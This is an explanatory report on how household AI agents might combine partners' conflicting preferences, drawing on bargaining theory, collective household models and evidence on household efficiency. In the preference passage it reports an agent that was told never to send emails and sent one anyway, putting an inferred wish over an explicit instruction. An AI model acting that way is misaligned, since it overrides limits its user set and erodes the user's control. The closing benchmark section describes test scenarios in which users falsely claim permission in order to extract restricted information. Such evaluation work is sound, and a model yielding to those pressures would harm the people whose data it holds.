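# Aggregating household members' preferences when their AI agents negotiate joint decisions

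## What AI agents do for households and how joint decisions are modelled

A household AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for people who live together. It may read their email and calendars, keep lists, fill in forms and, with their permission, deal with outsiders. Many of these tasks involve joint decisions. A couple shares a home, and often a car and a budget, but the partners do not always want the same thing from them. If they leave part of a joint decision to software, it needs a way to turn two sets of preferences into one choice. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how families do this themselves, and most of the concepts that designers of household agents need come from that work and from bargaining theory.

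### Household agents in late 2026

The clearest product example is CC, an experimental agent from Google. Google (2025) released it on 16 December 2025 as an assistant for one person. It connected to that person's Gmail, Calendar and Drive and emailed a briefing every morning. On 17 September 2026 Google announced a family version. Oberoi (2026) describes how the family version works in *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern*. Up to six people share one CC, which now has its own Google account instead of working through a member's. It can access only what each member chooses to share. From this it compiles a daily family brief and adds dates and to-dos to a shared calendar or task list. It can also fill in permission slips, draft shopping lists and plan a week's meals, but it does not submit forms or make payments by itself. CC answers only members of the group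 and needs permission before it passes on information or acts outside the household, according to *Google Turns CC Into a Family AI Agent* (Blake, 2026). For now, the family version is available only to adults in the United States.

All of this is coordination. Writing for Google in *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*, Shane (2026) presented CC as a way to spend less time on logistics. Lilly (2026), in *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos*, quoted a passage of Google's post whose examples are school schedules, sports practices, bills and dinner. Neither Oberoi nor Blake describes what CC does when two members want different things. Suppose one parent shares an invitation to a work dinner on the evening of the other's choir rehearsal. A shared calendar will show the clash, but the parents still have to settle which of them stays home with the children. Neither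 account explains whether the rule about permission lets one member alone approve an action that affects all six.

Some families have gone further than CC allows. Axios' *AI moves into family life* cites Jesse Genet, a former startup chief executive with seven children in a blended family, whose agents shop for groceries, help run a homeschooling schedule and handle legal and financial paperwork. Genet is an unusual case. The same article cites a Lurie Children's Hospital survey in which 81% of parents had used AI for parenting tasks, but that figure covers any use at all, so it gives little idea of how many families delegate decisions. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Axios that when one person brings an AI system into the home, it affects everyone who lives there.

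Companies are also planning agents that serve one person each. In an August essay reported by Osmonbekov (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, described a "personal superintelligence" that works for its user around the clock, at home and elsewhere. If two partners each had one, two agents with different instructions would be helping to run the same household.

### Research on agents that handle disagreement

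At least one research prototype addresses conflicts that CC's published descriptions do not cover. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) present a single agent for a whole home that weighs competing needs, such as those of a child who likes bright lights and a neurodivergent relative who needs dim ones. They refined the design in a two-hour online workshop with 12 participants and compared the agent with a system of several models. Their abstract gives fairness scores of 90% for the single agent and 85% for the alternative, while their introduction gives 82% and 61% for what they call fairness mediation. Both comparisons favour the single agent, but the gap is 5 points in one and 21 in the other. A workshop of 12 people also cannot show how a family would respond to the agent's decisions over months.

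As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study in which real couples' separate AI agents negotiated with each other. Searches of preprints, the web and the news found none, but they did not cover medical databases.

The work closest to this topic simulates families. *PEMAND* (Sun, Sameen and colleagues, 2026) assigns each language-model agent the role of a household member, such as a mother, father or child, to predict decisions that real households reported in travel and relocation surveys. A model first turns survey answers into a first-person profile of each member. Each agent then proposes a decision alone, so that the agents don't influence each other's opening positions. The system combines the proposals into a first household estimate by adding them up (for a number of trips, say) or by majority vote (for a yes or no). The agents then take turns discussing the estimate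 for a limited number of rounds. A separate moderator model checks every contribution, and the system regenerates those that break character or ignore the household's constraints. If the agents still disagree at the end, the system takes the median or majority answer.

Sun and colleagues report that the method predicts better than the leading alternatives. But predicting a household's decisions is a different aim from representing its members' preferences. If one partner always gets their way, an accurate simulation would reproduce that pattern and score well for it. The closing vote also produces no decision when a couple disagrees.

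Experiments with real people come closer to the household case in other respects. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants played three-person bargaining games with the help of an AI adviser that made recommendations, a coach that gave feedback on request, or a delegate that acted for them. The delegate resembles a personal agent, but the players were not couples. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports two small studies, with 38 and 22 participants, of an AI system that prepared people for mediation of a roommate conflict. The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to family disputes. In *Supporting Couples' Social Well-being in Daily Life* (2026), real couples helped design AI tools for their own use. One couple sketched a messaging assistant that would notice when a conflict was starting and help them work it out. They wanted it to mediate without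 prescribing solutions. This is evidence of what one couple would accept, and no agents bargained in the study.

Findings from experiments with strangers, who can take a deal and leave, are at best a starting point for designing household agents. Partners have to live with the result, usually care about each other to some degree, and will soon have another disagreement. For the rest, designers have to rely on theory, which is easiest to follow with an example couple.

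### Ana and Ben's decision

Ana and Ben live together, and Ana has a job offer in another city. Each has scored four options from 0 to 100.

| Option | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| P: move to the city of the new job | 90 | 30 |
| Q: move to a town in between | 60 | 55 |
| R: stay, and Ana works part-time at a distance | 56 | 57 |
| S: stay, and Ana declines the job | 20 | 95 |

A *principal* is a person an AI agent acts for. If Ana has an agent that argues her case, she is its principal. If she and Ben both instruct one agent, it has two principals who disagree, which makes its task harder. An agent can make mistakes even with a single principal. Genet gave one of her agents access to her inbox and told it never to send emails on her behalf, but Moneywise reports that it sent one after she complained about having to write it. The agent put a wish it had inferred ahead of her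 explicit instruction. Ben's agent could similarly mistake a grumble about the new city for a refusal to move. The couple could use one shared agent, a personal agent each, or a mediator that represents neither of them, but in each case somebody has to specify who the principals are.

The scores in the table stand for *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for one person, judged by that person's own preferences. Utility covers whatever the person cares about, so Ben's 30 for moving may include some pleasure at Ana's success, without which the score might have been 10. Scores in the same column can be compared, and they show that Ana slightly prefers Q to R and strongly prefers either to S. Comparing scores across a row requires the further assumption that Ana and Ben use the scale in the same way. Without it, Ana's 60 and Ben's 55 for the town in between do not prove that she would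 be happier there than he would.

### The household as a single decision-maker

The older, *unitary* model treats a household as if it were one person, with one set of preferences and one budget. The household chooses whatever it ranks highest among the things it can afford. The difficulty is explaining where that single ranking comes from when the household contains several people.

In a 1956 article on social indifference curves, Paul Samuelson assumed that family members share a consensus on how much each one's well-being should count and divide their income accordingly. The family's purchases then look like those of a single consumer. Samuelson did not explain how a family reaches this consensus.

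In 1974, Gary Becker proposed a mechanism in which one member controls most of the money and cares about the others. Suppose Ben is that member and always transfers enough to Ana to split their joint income equally, while Ana cares only about her own share. If she does something that costs her $100 and brings Ben $300, their joint income rises by $200, and Ben's transfers leave her $100 better off. Although she is selfish, she gains by maximising their joint income. Becker called this result the rotten kid theorem, and it would mean that a family with one generous provider behaves as though it had that provider's preferences.

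The mechanism depends on money, and Theodore Bergstrom showed in 1989 that the theorem requires *transferable utility*, meaning that members can pass well-being to one another at a fixed rate, as they can cash. Ana and Ben's choice does not fit this condition well, because Ben can pay for more of the dinners out but cannot give Ana part of his enjoyment of staying. Studies have also found that what families buy depends on whether the mother or the father receives a benefit, whereas the unitary view implies that the recipient makes no difference because all income goes into one pot.

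A shared agent that keeps one profile of "what this family likes" is a unitary model in software, and its single ranking depends on how it weighs each person's preferences. If it adds Ana's and Ben's scores, it will choose P, which totals 120, against 115 for Q and S and 113 for R. If it has learned mainly from Ben, because he gives it most of its instructions, it may rank S first. Telling the couple that the household prefers S would hide Ana's score of 20 for that option.

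### The household as a bargain between its members

Around 1980 economists began to model husband and wife as two people with separate preferences who bargain over what to do. Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown published one such model in 1980, and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney another in 1981. (The later *collective model* drops the details of the bargaining and assumes only that its outcome is efficient.) Household agents fit this view better than one that gives the household a single set of preferences, because a personal agent needs a principal with preferences of their own. This view relies mainly on three ideas.

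An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no member can be made better off without making another worse off. Suppose the couple had a fifth option, in which Ana takes the job and commutes every day, and each scored it 50. Both would prefer Q, which they scored 60 and 55, or R, which they scored 56 and 57. Commuting is therefore inefficient, and no sensible procedure should choose it. A switch that benefits at least one person and harms nobody is a Pareto improvement, and finding such switches is a plausible job for an AI system. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of online participants negotiated a deal. In one of the two conditions, each participant then talked to an AI agent that tried to learn what both sides wanted and drew up a new proposal, which they were free to reject. The instructions called these proposals "win-win improvements".

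Between the four options in the table there are no such improvements left. Going down the table from P to S, Ana's scores fall at every step, from 90 to 60 to 56 to 20, and Ben's rise at every step, from 30 to 55 to 57 to 95. Whichever two options one compares, Ana prefers the upper one and Ben the lower. All four are Pareto efficient, including the two that leave one partner miserable, and so efficiency alone cannot decide between them. (This holds for the options as they stand. If the scores also reflect how each partner feels about risk, a lottery with a 58% chance of P and a 42% chance of S would be worth 60.6 to Ana and 57.3 to Ben, slightly more than either Q or R gives them. Few couples would choose a city that way.)

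To choose among efficient outcomes, bargaining theory starts from the *threat point*, which is what each member gets if they reach no agreement. Nobody has to make a threat. The threat point sets a minimum for each member, because no one will accept less than they could have without a deal. In *Fertility Choices with Career Risk* (2025), a theoretical model, a husband and wife bargain over how many children to have, and the threat point is having none. They remain childless if no number of children would leave both of them better off.

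The *Nash rule*, after the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the members' gains over the threat point. Written out, with a and b for Ana's and Ben's utilities and a₀ and b₀ for their threat points, it maximises

(a − a₀) × (b − b₀).

In a simple example, Ana and Ben have ten hours' use of a car to divide over a weekend. Each values every hour the same, and without an agreement neither of them drives. An even split gives the highest product of their gains, 5 × 5 = 25, while a split of six hours and four gives 24 and more lopsided splits give less. If Ben's sister would lend him her car for four hours if the talks failed, his threat point rises from 0 to 4. The best split is then three hours for Ana and seven for Ben, so that each gains three over the threat point and the product is 9. His sister's offer gets Ben two extra hours even though he never borrows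 her car.

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of two language models haggling as buyer and seller, lists them in its definition of the rule. The outcome must be Pareto efficient, and two people in identical positions must receive the same. The choice must not change if an option that the rule did not choose is removed, or if one person's scores are put on a different scale. The last condition is useful for Ana and Ben, whose scales may not match. If Ben had used numbers from 0 to 200 and doubled all his scores, the sum of the scores would favour S, with 210, instead of P. Under the Nash rule, every product would double, provided that his threat point doubled too, and the same option would win.

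The haggling study used the Nash rule as a benchmark for the agents' deals. The rule assumes that both sides' preferences are known, so agents that bluff or misread each other may not reach the outcome it picks. The fertility model uses a weighted version, which raises the husband's gain to a power ρ between 0 and 1 and the wife's gain to the power 1 − ρ. When ρ is one half, the two gains count equally, as in the plain Nash rule, and a higher ρ favours the husband.

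For the job offer, with a threat point of 0 for both partners, the rule gives products of 2,700 for P, 3,300 for Q, 3,192 for R and 1,900 for S. It selects Q, the town in between, by a small margin over R. The zeros are placeholders, and the result is sensitive to them. If Ana could instead expect 10 without an agreement and Ben 40, P would be ruled out because Ben would do better with no deal. Q would yield 50 × 15 = 750, R 46 × 17 = 782 and S 10 × 55 = 550. The rule would then select R, in which the couple stays and Ana works part-time at a distance. Ana would get 56 instead of 60 and Ben 57 instead of 55, though neither had changed their mind about any of the four options.

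## Measuring whose preferences prevail in a household

The way Ana and Ben settled their differences before they had software to help may have given one of them more influence than the other. An agent that learns from their bank statements and calendars will pick up any imbalance along with their tastes. The agent has to measure this imbalance before it can respond sensibly, and economists have tried to measure such imbalances since the 1980s with the collective model. Chiappori (1988), in *Rational Household Labor Supply*, proposed treating a household as two people with separate preferences who make Pareto efficient decisions.

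### A weighted sum of two utilities

A household that always chooses efficiently behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

μ × Ana's utility + (1 − μ) × Ben's utility.

The number μ is Ana's *Pareto weight*, and Ben's is 1 − μ. In their survey *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions*, Chiappori and Mazzocco (2017) interpret the weight as relative decision power. If μ is 0, Ana has no say, and if it is 1, she controls every choice. In between, a higher μ moves the household towards efficient outcomes she likes better.

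This works for choices that can vary smoothly, such as how to divide a budget, but not for a choice between a few fixed options. In Ana's job decision, the weighted sum is highest for P when μ is above 0.48 and for S when it is below. No weight makes it highest for Q or R, although both are efficient. A weight an agent estimated from the couple's spending is therefore a poor guide to where they would agree to live.

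For a budget, suppose the couple has $6,000 a month to divide between things only Ana uses, things only Ben uses and a good they share, such as their flat. Each partner's utility is

ln(private spending) + a × ln(shared spending).

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar count for less than the one before. The number a measures how much a person cares about the shared good compared with private spending, and is 1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. With these utilities, the best budget divides the money in proportion to the weights on the three logarithms. The weights are μ for Ana's private spending, 1 − μ for Ben's, and μ × 1 + (1 − μ) × 0.5 for the shared good. When μ is 0.4, they are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, which sum to 1.7, so Ana's private spending is 0.4/1.7 of $6,000, or $1,412.

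| Ana's Pareto weight | Spent on Ana | Spent on Ben | Spent on the shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $1,412 | $2,118 | $2,471 |
| 0.6 | $2,000 | $1,333 | $2,667 |

The couple's tastes and income are the same in both rows, but spending on Ana rises by 42%. Spending on the shared good also rises, because she cares about it more than Ben does, but only by 8%.

Economists often describe the same outcome in dollars, with a *sharing rule*. In a household with only private goods, whose members care only about their own consumption, any efficient decision is equivalent to the partners dividing their income and each spending their part as they like. The sharing rule is that division. If there is also a shared good, they first choose how much to spend on it and then divide what remains. With a weight of 0.4 for Ana, the couple sets aside $2,471 for the flat and splits the other $3,529 in the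 ratio 40 to 60. The rule describes the outcome of the couple's decision, and Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, stress that couples need not follow it knowingly.

### What purchases reveal about the weights

An agent that could see the couple's accounts and knew who used what might divide $1,412 by $2,118, get two thirds, and conclude that Ana's weight is 0.4. That conclusion would be right in this example, but only because the agent also knew the exact form of both utility functions.

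The agent cannot observe the scale of Ana's and Ben's utilities. If it doubled all the values of Ben's utility, it would have to halve his weight from 0.6 to 0.3 to explain the same purchases. Ana's weight of 0.4 would then become 0.57 once the two weights were rescaled to sum to 1. She would appear to have more influence than Ben instead of less, even though the couple's spending was identical. A Pareto weight therefore cannot measure fairness by itself.

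Affection causes a related problem. Suppose both partners have a weight of 0.5, but Ana cares about Ben's enjoyment half as much as about her own, while he cares only about his. The weighted sum then contains 0.5 of Ana's own enjoyment and 0.75 of Ben's, which is again a ratio of 40 to 60. The couple therefore buys what it would buy if Ana were selfish and had a weight of 0.4. This illustrates the general result in Chiappori and Mazzocco's survey that every efficient choice of a caring couple is also an efficient choice of a selfish couple with some set of weights. An agent that "corrected" the budget in Ana's favour might be overriding her generosity, but leaving the budget alone might preserve an arrangement she resents.

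Records often will not show who used what. At a weight of 0.4, the couple spends a total of $3,529 on private goods and $2,471 on the shared one. If both partners had a taste of 0.7 for the shared good, the two totals would not depend on Ana's weight. If her weight never changed, the weighted sum would be one fixed utility function. Chiappori and Mazzocco point out that such a couple is indistinguishable from the single decision-maker of the unitary model.

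It is easier to detect how a partner's share of household spending changes than how large it is. In a 1992 article on households with only private goods, Chiappori showed how to recover the sharing rule, which divides income between partners, from each partner's working hours, up to a constant. An observer could learn, for example, that an extra $100 of household income raises Ana's spending by $30, but not whether she started from $1,200 or $1,500. Knowing who consumes at least one good helps with the estimation. *Income and Outcomes* (Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues, 1994) used such information to estimate how Canadian couples without children divided their spending, assuming the couples were efficient. Each partner's share depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages and on the couple's lifetime wealth.

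Children make the inference much harder, because parents devote much of their time and money to the children's welfare, which nobody can observe directly. In *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children*, Gauthier (2024) notes that researchers cannot identify the sharing rule at all in this case without further assumptions. They usually assume constant returns, meaning that doubling the parents' time and money doubles the children's welfare. Gauthier estimates from Dutch data that doubling them raises it by only about 35%. If that is right, the usual assumption is false. A household agent that sees Ana pay for the swimming lessons has little basis for deciding whether to count them as spending on her, on Ben or on neither.

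### Testing the model with distribution factors

Researchers can't observe the Pareto weights directly, so they look for *distribution factors*, which can shift the weights without changing preferences or the total budget. Ana's share of the couple's income is one, but their total income is not, because it limits what they can buy. Studies have also used the partners' relative ages, the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market, and divorce law.

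If any distribution factor affects what a household buys, the unitary model is wrong. With two of them, researchers can also test whether the household is efficient. The reasoning is that all distribution factors act through the same number, μ. Starting from 0.4, each additional hundredth of weight for Ana raises spending on her by about $31.10 and on the shared good by $10.40, and lowers spending on Ben by $41.50. Suppose that a rise in her share of the income adds one hundredth to her weight, and a change in the marriage market adds two. The change in the marriage market must then have twice the effect of the income share on every item in the budget. For any two goods i and j and distribution factors z₁ and z₂,

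(effect of z₁ on i) ÷ (effect of z₂ on i) = (effect of z₁ on j) ÷ (effect of z₂ on j).

Economists call this *distribution factor proportionality*. If the change in the marriage market had twice the other factor's effect on Ana's clothes but three times its effect on the rent, then either the couple was not efficient or one of the factors had changed their tastes as well as the weight. Bourguignon and colleagues prove that, when prices do not vary, the condition is necessary and sufficient, so any spending pattern that meets it could have come from an efficient household. With a single distribution factor, every pattern passes the test unless the researcher makes extra assumptions about which goods are private.

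They also give a version that is easier to apply. Once an observer knows how much the household spends on one good that responds to the weight μ, other distribution factors should not improve predictions of the rest of the budget, because spending on that good already carries all the information about μ. Fernández (2023), in *Does personality affect the allocation of resources within households?*, applied this version to 1,130 observations of Dutch couples, using personality differences between partners as distribution factors. The data did not reject efficiency. Women who were more conscientious than their partners, or had higher self-esteem, received a larger share of the household's resources. But Fernández had complete personality data for only 583 of the couples and filled in the rest from other years. The test also assumes that a gap in conscientiousness affects only the couple's bargaining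 and not what they want to buy, which is hard to verify.

When prices vary, there is another test. For one person, after an adjustment for real income, a rise in the price of tea affects purchases of coffee exactly as much as a rise in the price of coffee affects purchases of tea. In a couple, this symmetry can fail because prices may also change the weights on the partners' preferences. Martin Browning and Chiappori showed in 1998 that if the couple is efficient, the whole departure from symmetry must come through one number, the relative weight. In matrix terms, the table of price responses must be a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank one. Canadian spending data were consistent with that restriction.

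These results are weaker evidence of efficiency than they appear, because an inefficient household can also meet the proportionality condition. Chiappori and Mazzocco cite a 2015 model by Chiappori and Jesse Naidoo in which partners do not cooperate and each pays for different shared goods. The outcome meets the condition but is generally inefficient.

### Who receives the money

The evidence against the unitary model is stronger. Chiappori and Mazzocco report that studies generally reject its simplest prediction, *income pooling*, in which household members combine all their income. Blundell, Chiappori and colleagues (2006) rejected the unitary model but not the collective model for British couples without children, and estimated that wages strongly influence bargaining power. But wages partly depend on the couple's own decisions. If Ben works fewer hours because Ana's career has always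 come first, his low earnings result from her influence and may also contribute to it. Changes in government benefits avoid part of this problem.

In the best-known case, the British government in the late 1970s replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit paid to mothers. In 1997 Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales compared what families bought before and after the change, and found that spending on women's and children's clothing had risen relative to spending on men's. Clothing suits this comparison because it is one of the few items in a household survey with an obvious user. But the reform reached the whole country at about the same time, so other changes in those years could have contributed.

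South Africa extended its old-age pension to most of the black population in the early 1990s. By 1993 the payment was about twice the median income per person in rural areas, and many pensioners lived with their grandchildren. Esther Duflo's 2003 study compared the height and weight of young children in these homes. Girls who lived with a woman receiving the pension were considerably better nourished, while boys gained little. Pensions paid to men had no similar effect. Bourguignon and colleagues treat the recipient's sex as a typical distribution factor. Because pensioners are not always part of a couple, the finding is about control of money in the wider family and does not directly measure the balance of power between spouses.

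In Mexico, a programme that began in 1997 paid mothers in poor villages if their children attended school and had health checks. Officials chose at random which villages would start first, so researchers could compare similar families with and without the money. In 2014, Orazio Attanasio and Valérie Lechene used the programme as one distribution factor, and the relative size and wealth of the husband's and wife's family networks as another. Families usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they grow richer, but the families that received the payments did not, which suggests that the money also changed whose preferences counted. The two factors passed the proportionality test. But because all the payments went to women and the programme included conditions and health advice, the experiment alone cannot separate the effect of paying mothers from that of the programme as a whole.

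Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro made that separation in a trial in rural Kenya, published in 2016. The charity GiveDirectly gave poor households either $404 or $1,525, adjusted for local prices, with either the husband or the wife chosen at random to receive it. Nine months after the transfers began, monthly consumption was $193, compared with $158 without them. But there were few differences between households where the wife received the money and those where the husband did.

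This is the cleanest design of the four, and its result is a reason for caution about assuming that a payment to one partner always shifts power. It doesn't show that power is irrelevant, because a single windfall may change a couple's balance less than a monthly pension for life. The result may also depend on which outcomes are measured. In Ana and Ben's budget, a large shift in her weight changed spending on the shared good by only 8%, and that spending would not have changed if they had cared about the good equally. Household totals for food or assets can stay much the same while the division between the partners changes considerably. The British study could better detect such a shift because it looked at men's and women's clothes separately.

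Researchers must also decide which partner's income is whose. Josephson (2022), in *Intra-Household Management of Resources*, studied 850 farming households in Malawi in 2010 and 2013. Men and women there tend to grow different crops, so the same rainfall can raise one partner's income and not the other's. If a family pooled all its income, such a shift would affect each kind of spending only through the total. Josephson rejected complete pooling but found partial pooling for food. Men's average income was 19,555 kwacha when Josephson assigned each crop's earnings to the main person in charge of them, but 5,846 when jointly managed earnings had their own category. Women's average income hardly changed. An AI agent that credits every deposit to the first name on a joint account would make the same error of counting shared income as one person's.

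### Whether couples are efficient

The discussion of weights so far assumes that the couple does not waste opportunities, but they may do so if they decide separately. Suppose Ana and Ben each control $3,000 of the $6,000, and each chooses how much to put towards the shared good, taking the other's contribution as given. Ana contributes $1,500 and keeps $1,500. Ben cares less about the shared good and her contribution is enough for him, so he contributes nothing and keeps $3,000. Both would prefer a budget of $1,200 for Ana, $2,400 for Ben and $2,400 for the shared good, although Ben would gain only slightly. They miss it because neither considers what a contribution is worth to the other.

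The example also affects how to read the Kenyan result. If Ben had $3,600 and Ana $2,400, he would contribute $600 and she $900, and they would still end up with the same three amounts. In that range, who receives the money makes no difference, even though the couple is not cooperating. So a finding that a household pools its income does not prove that it acts as one.

Tests of household consumption rarely find inefficiency. In *Efficiency in Household Decision Making*, Choukhmane, Goodman and O'Dea (2024) list studies from eight countries that did not reject efficiency. Most of these studies check whether spending follows the pattern that efficiency predicts, without comparing it with a known best choice. When researchers can work out the best choice, the evidence for efficiency is weaker.

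In 1996, Christopher Udry tested whether farming households in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives cultivate separate plots, use their resources efficiently. An efficient family would spread labour and fertiliser so that an extra hour or bag added as much to the harvest on one plot as on another, however it then divided the harvest. Udry compared plots in the same household planted with the same crop in the same year. Women's plots had lower yields because they received less labour and fertiliser per acre, and he estimated that families lost about 6% of their output as a result. Choukhmane and colleagues mention two objections from later research. Women may have less secure rights to their land, which changes how much it is worth investing in, and errors in measuring the plots could produce part of the gap.

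*Do Opposites Detract?* (Schaner 2014) reports an experiment in which couples could forgo interest by saving in a lower-rate account. In western Kenya in 2009, 544 married couples could open a joint bank account and an individual account for each partner. Couples drew each account's six-month interest rate at random, from 0 to 10% for individual accounts and from 2 to 10% for joint ones. An efficient couple would put its savings wherever the rate was highest. Schaner also measured each partner's patience by having them choose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later.

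Schaner predicted that partners who differed in patience would save inefficiently. A wife who wants to save but expects her husband to empty the joint account has a reason to use her own, even at a lower interest rate. Among couples whose joint account paid the most, 8% of those with similar patience still saved in an individual account, compared with 19 to 23% of the others. Couples who differed in patience also gave up at least 52% more interest. The sums were small, since the couples who saved at all held about $12.50 on average. Schaner could not assign patience at random, so some other difference between the couples might be responsible, although the result held when she controlled for education, literacy and several measures of how they made decisions.

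The largest study comes from the United States, where many employers match their employees' retirement contributions at different rates, up to a limit. Suppose a wife and husband want to save $600 each. Her employer adds a dollar for every dollar she contributes, up to $1,000, and his adds 50 cents. The employers add $900 in total if each spouse contributes $600, but $1,100 if she contributes $1,000 of the couple's $1,200 and he contributes the other $200.

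Choukhmane and colleagues combined the rules of more than 5,000 retirement plans with tax records. In their main sample of 184,620 couples, 19.3% could have collected more by moving contributions from one spouse's account to the other's. These couples lost an average of $757 a year, with a median of $383. Some of the other couples may have reached the best split by luck. To estimate how often that happens, the researchers paired people with strangers who resembled their real spouses, and 33.1% of these artificial couples lost money. If real couples who don't coordinate lose money at the same rate, about 58% of real couples were not coordinating. According to NBER's *Do Married Couples Coordinate Their Retirement Savings Efficiently?* (2023), a summary of an earlier version of the study, more than half of the couples who lost money were still losing it four years later.

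This is unusually good evidence, because the best choice can be calculated and real money is at stake. Protection against divorce does not easily explain the loss, since savings made during a marriage generally count as joint property whichever account they are in. The published article, *Efficiency in Household Decision-Making* (Choukhmane, Goodman and O'Dea, 2025), attributes the losses both to financial mistakes and to deliberate choices, the latter especially where trust and commitment are weak.

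Support for the part about trust is mixed. In the tax records, couples with a mortgage were 2.4 percentage points less likely to lose money, and couples who later divorced were 1.8 points more likely. Both differences are in the expected direction, but such signs of commitment account for only about 0.1% of the variation between couples. The evidence is clearer in a survey of about 1,000 married people, where 39.8% gave up some of the employers' money in a hypothetical version of the choice. The researchers classed slightly more of these cases as deliberate than as accidental. When the best choice meant putting all the savings in the spouse's account, 31.5% of women and 24.7% of men deliberately declined it, compared with about 14% of each when it did not require giving up control. Some people were apparently willing to give up money to keep savings in their own name.

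Schaner suggests one way to reconcile these findings with the success of the consumption tests. Studies of what couples buy at a given time mostly find efficiency, while studies of saving and mutual insurance mostly do not. A couple deciding on tonight's dinner has to agree, but a couple saving together for ten years also has to trust each other to keep to the agreement. The Burkina Faso farms fit this explanation only loosely, but there too one partner has to work on a harvest that the other controls.

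### What a household agent could recover

An agent with access to both partners' accounts and calendars would have better data than most of these studies. It could see who bought what, who gave up which evening, and what changed after one partner's pay rose or a benefit started going to the other. From this it could estimate which partner had gained influence, and perhaps how much. It might tell Ana and Ben that, since his promotion, spending on him had grown by $200 a month and spending on her had fallen by $150, which they could then discuss. But an estimate that Ana's weight in the household is 0.4 would depend on assumptions about tastes, affection and scale that the agent cannot check from records.

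Weak trust makes even the modest version unreliable. In the month when the couple decides separately, $1,500 goes to Ana, $3,000 to Ben and $1,500 to the flat. An agent that assumes efficiency will infer from the private spending that Ana's weight is one third. But an efficient couple with that weight and the partners' true tastes would spend $2,400 on the flat. Without information about their tastes, the agent can make the figures fit only by underestimating how much both partners care about the flat, for instance by giving each a taste of one third instead of 1 and 0.5. It would mistake a failure to cooperate for a lack of interest, and a budget based on those estimates would keep the flat underfunded.

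Partners who distrust each other are also likely to share less with the agent. Google's CC, for example, can use only what each member chooses to share, and hidden income would distort any estimate of who gets what. The retirement study suggests that an agent could still help people who lose an employer's contribution by accident, since they need only the arithmetic, which software that can read both plans could do in seconds. Those who give it up on purpose may already know how much they are losing, and want assurance about who will control the money afterwards.

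## Choosing between one shared agent, one agent each and a mediator

How much Ana and Ben tell an agent depends on whose agent it is. Suppose they want to book a week's holiday, and Ben cannot travel in the first week of June because of a job interview he has not mentioned to Ana. With a shared agent, he has to decide whether to disclose the interview to a system that also takes instructions from her. A personal agent could turn down that week for him without giving a reason. With a mediator, he could give the reason in private, and the mediator could propose a different week to both of them.

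| | Shared agent | Personal agent | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who instructs it | Both partners | One partner | Both agree on its task, but neither directs its proposals |
| What it may use | What each partner shares with the household | What its principal allows, plus what the other side discloses | What each partner tells it, some of it in confidence |
| Whose side it takes | Both, under a rule they have agreed | Its principal's | Nobody's |
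| Who can overrule it | Either can stop an action, but only both can change the rule | Its principal | Either, by refusing a proposal |
| Decisions it suits | Tasks with a common aim, such as calendars and bills | Frequent, reversible disputes over time or money | Rare, important choices on which both hold something back |

Products can depart from these designs. For example, a company could sell a "shared" agent that in practice obeys whoever opened the account.

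### The shared agent's rule for conflicts

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the shared agent's task as choosing the action a that maximises

w₁ × U₁(a) + w₂ × U₂(a) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(a),

where Uᵢ is the utility of user i and wᵢ is that user's priority weight. Two hard limits restrict the choice. The agent may not satisfy a lower-ranking user at the expense of a conflicting request from a higher-ranking one, and it may not reveal private information to anyone whom its policy does not authorise.

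For a couple, this is the weighted sum used in the collective model. Economists try to infer the Pareto weights from a household's behavior, but here someone outside the agent has to supply them in advance. Yang and colleagues test whether models comply with explicit rules and leave the general problem of aggregating preferences to future work.

That leaves the hardest part, choosing the weights, to whoever configures the agent. In Ana's job decision, equal weights select P (moving to the new city), while 0.45 for Ana and 0.55 for Ben select S (declining the job), so a difference that both partners might miss in a settings menu determines where they live.

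Current software often has no separate role for a second user. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had only one user role, so the researchers put everyone's messages into it and labelled them with names. This matters because models rank instructions partly by role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and those above users' instructions. When two messages at the same level contradict each other, the later one takes precedence.

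Following the most recent instruction is sensible when one person has changed their mind. But if Ana asks at noon for the second week of June and Ben asks at one o'clock for the third, applying that rule literally gives Ben the choice because he wrote last. The developer of a household product, whose instructions outrank both partners', can prevent this by telling the model to treat contradictory requests from two members as a disagreement and to check with both. The model may still not comply, because OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully follow the specification.

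### How well models serve several users

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three tasks, with simulated office workers as the users. In the instruction task, users of different rank made conflicting requests. For example, a chief executive might want a project halted while an engineer wanted it continued. The model had to choose which requests to follow and then carry them out. In the access task, it had to protect restricted information, such as salaries, while some users falsely claimed to have permission or pressed it to hurry. In the meeting task, it had to find a time that suited every required participant. Half of the 216 meeting scenarios stated everyone's availability at the start, and in the rest the model had to ask for it.

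| Score out of 100 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right requests | 89.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 54.2 |
| Carrying them out | 92.2 | 93.1 | 89.3 | 34.5 |
| Keeping restricted information private | 98.1 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 91.3 |
| Serving authorised users | 92.9 | 84.1 | 60.4 | 86.6 |
| Scheduling meetings | 80.1 | 69.4 | 68.5 | 22.9 |

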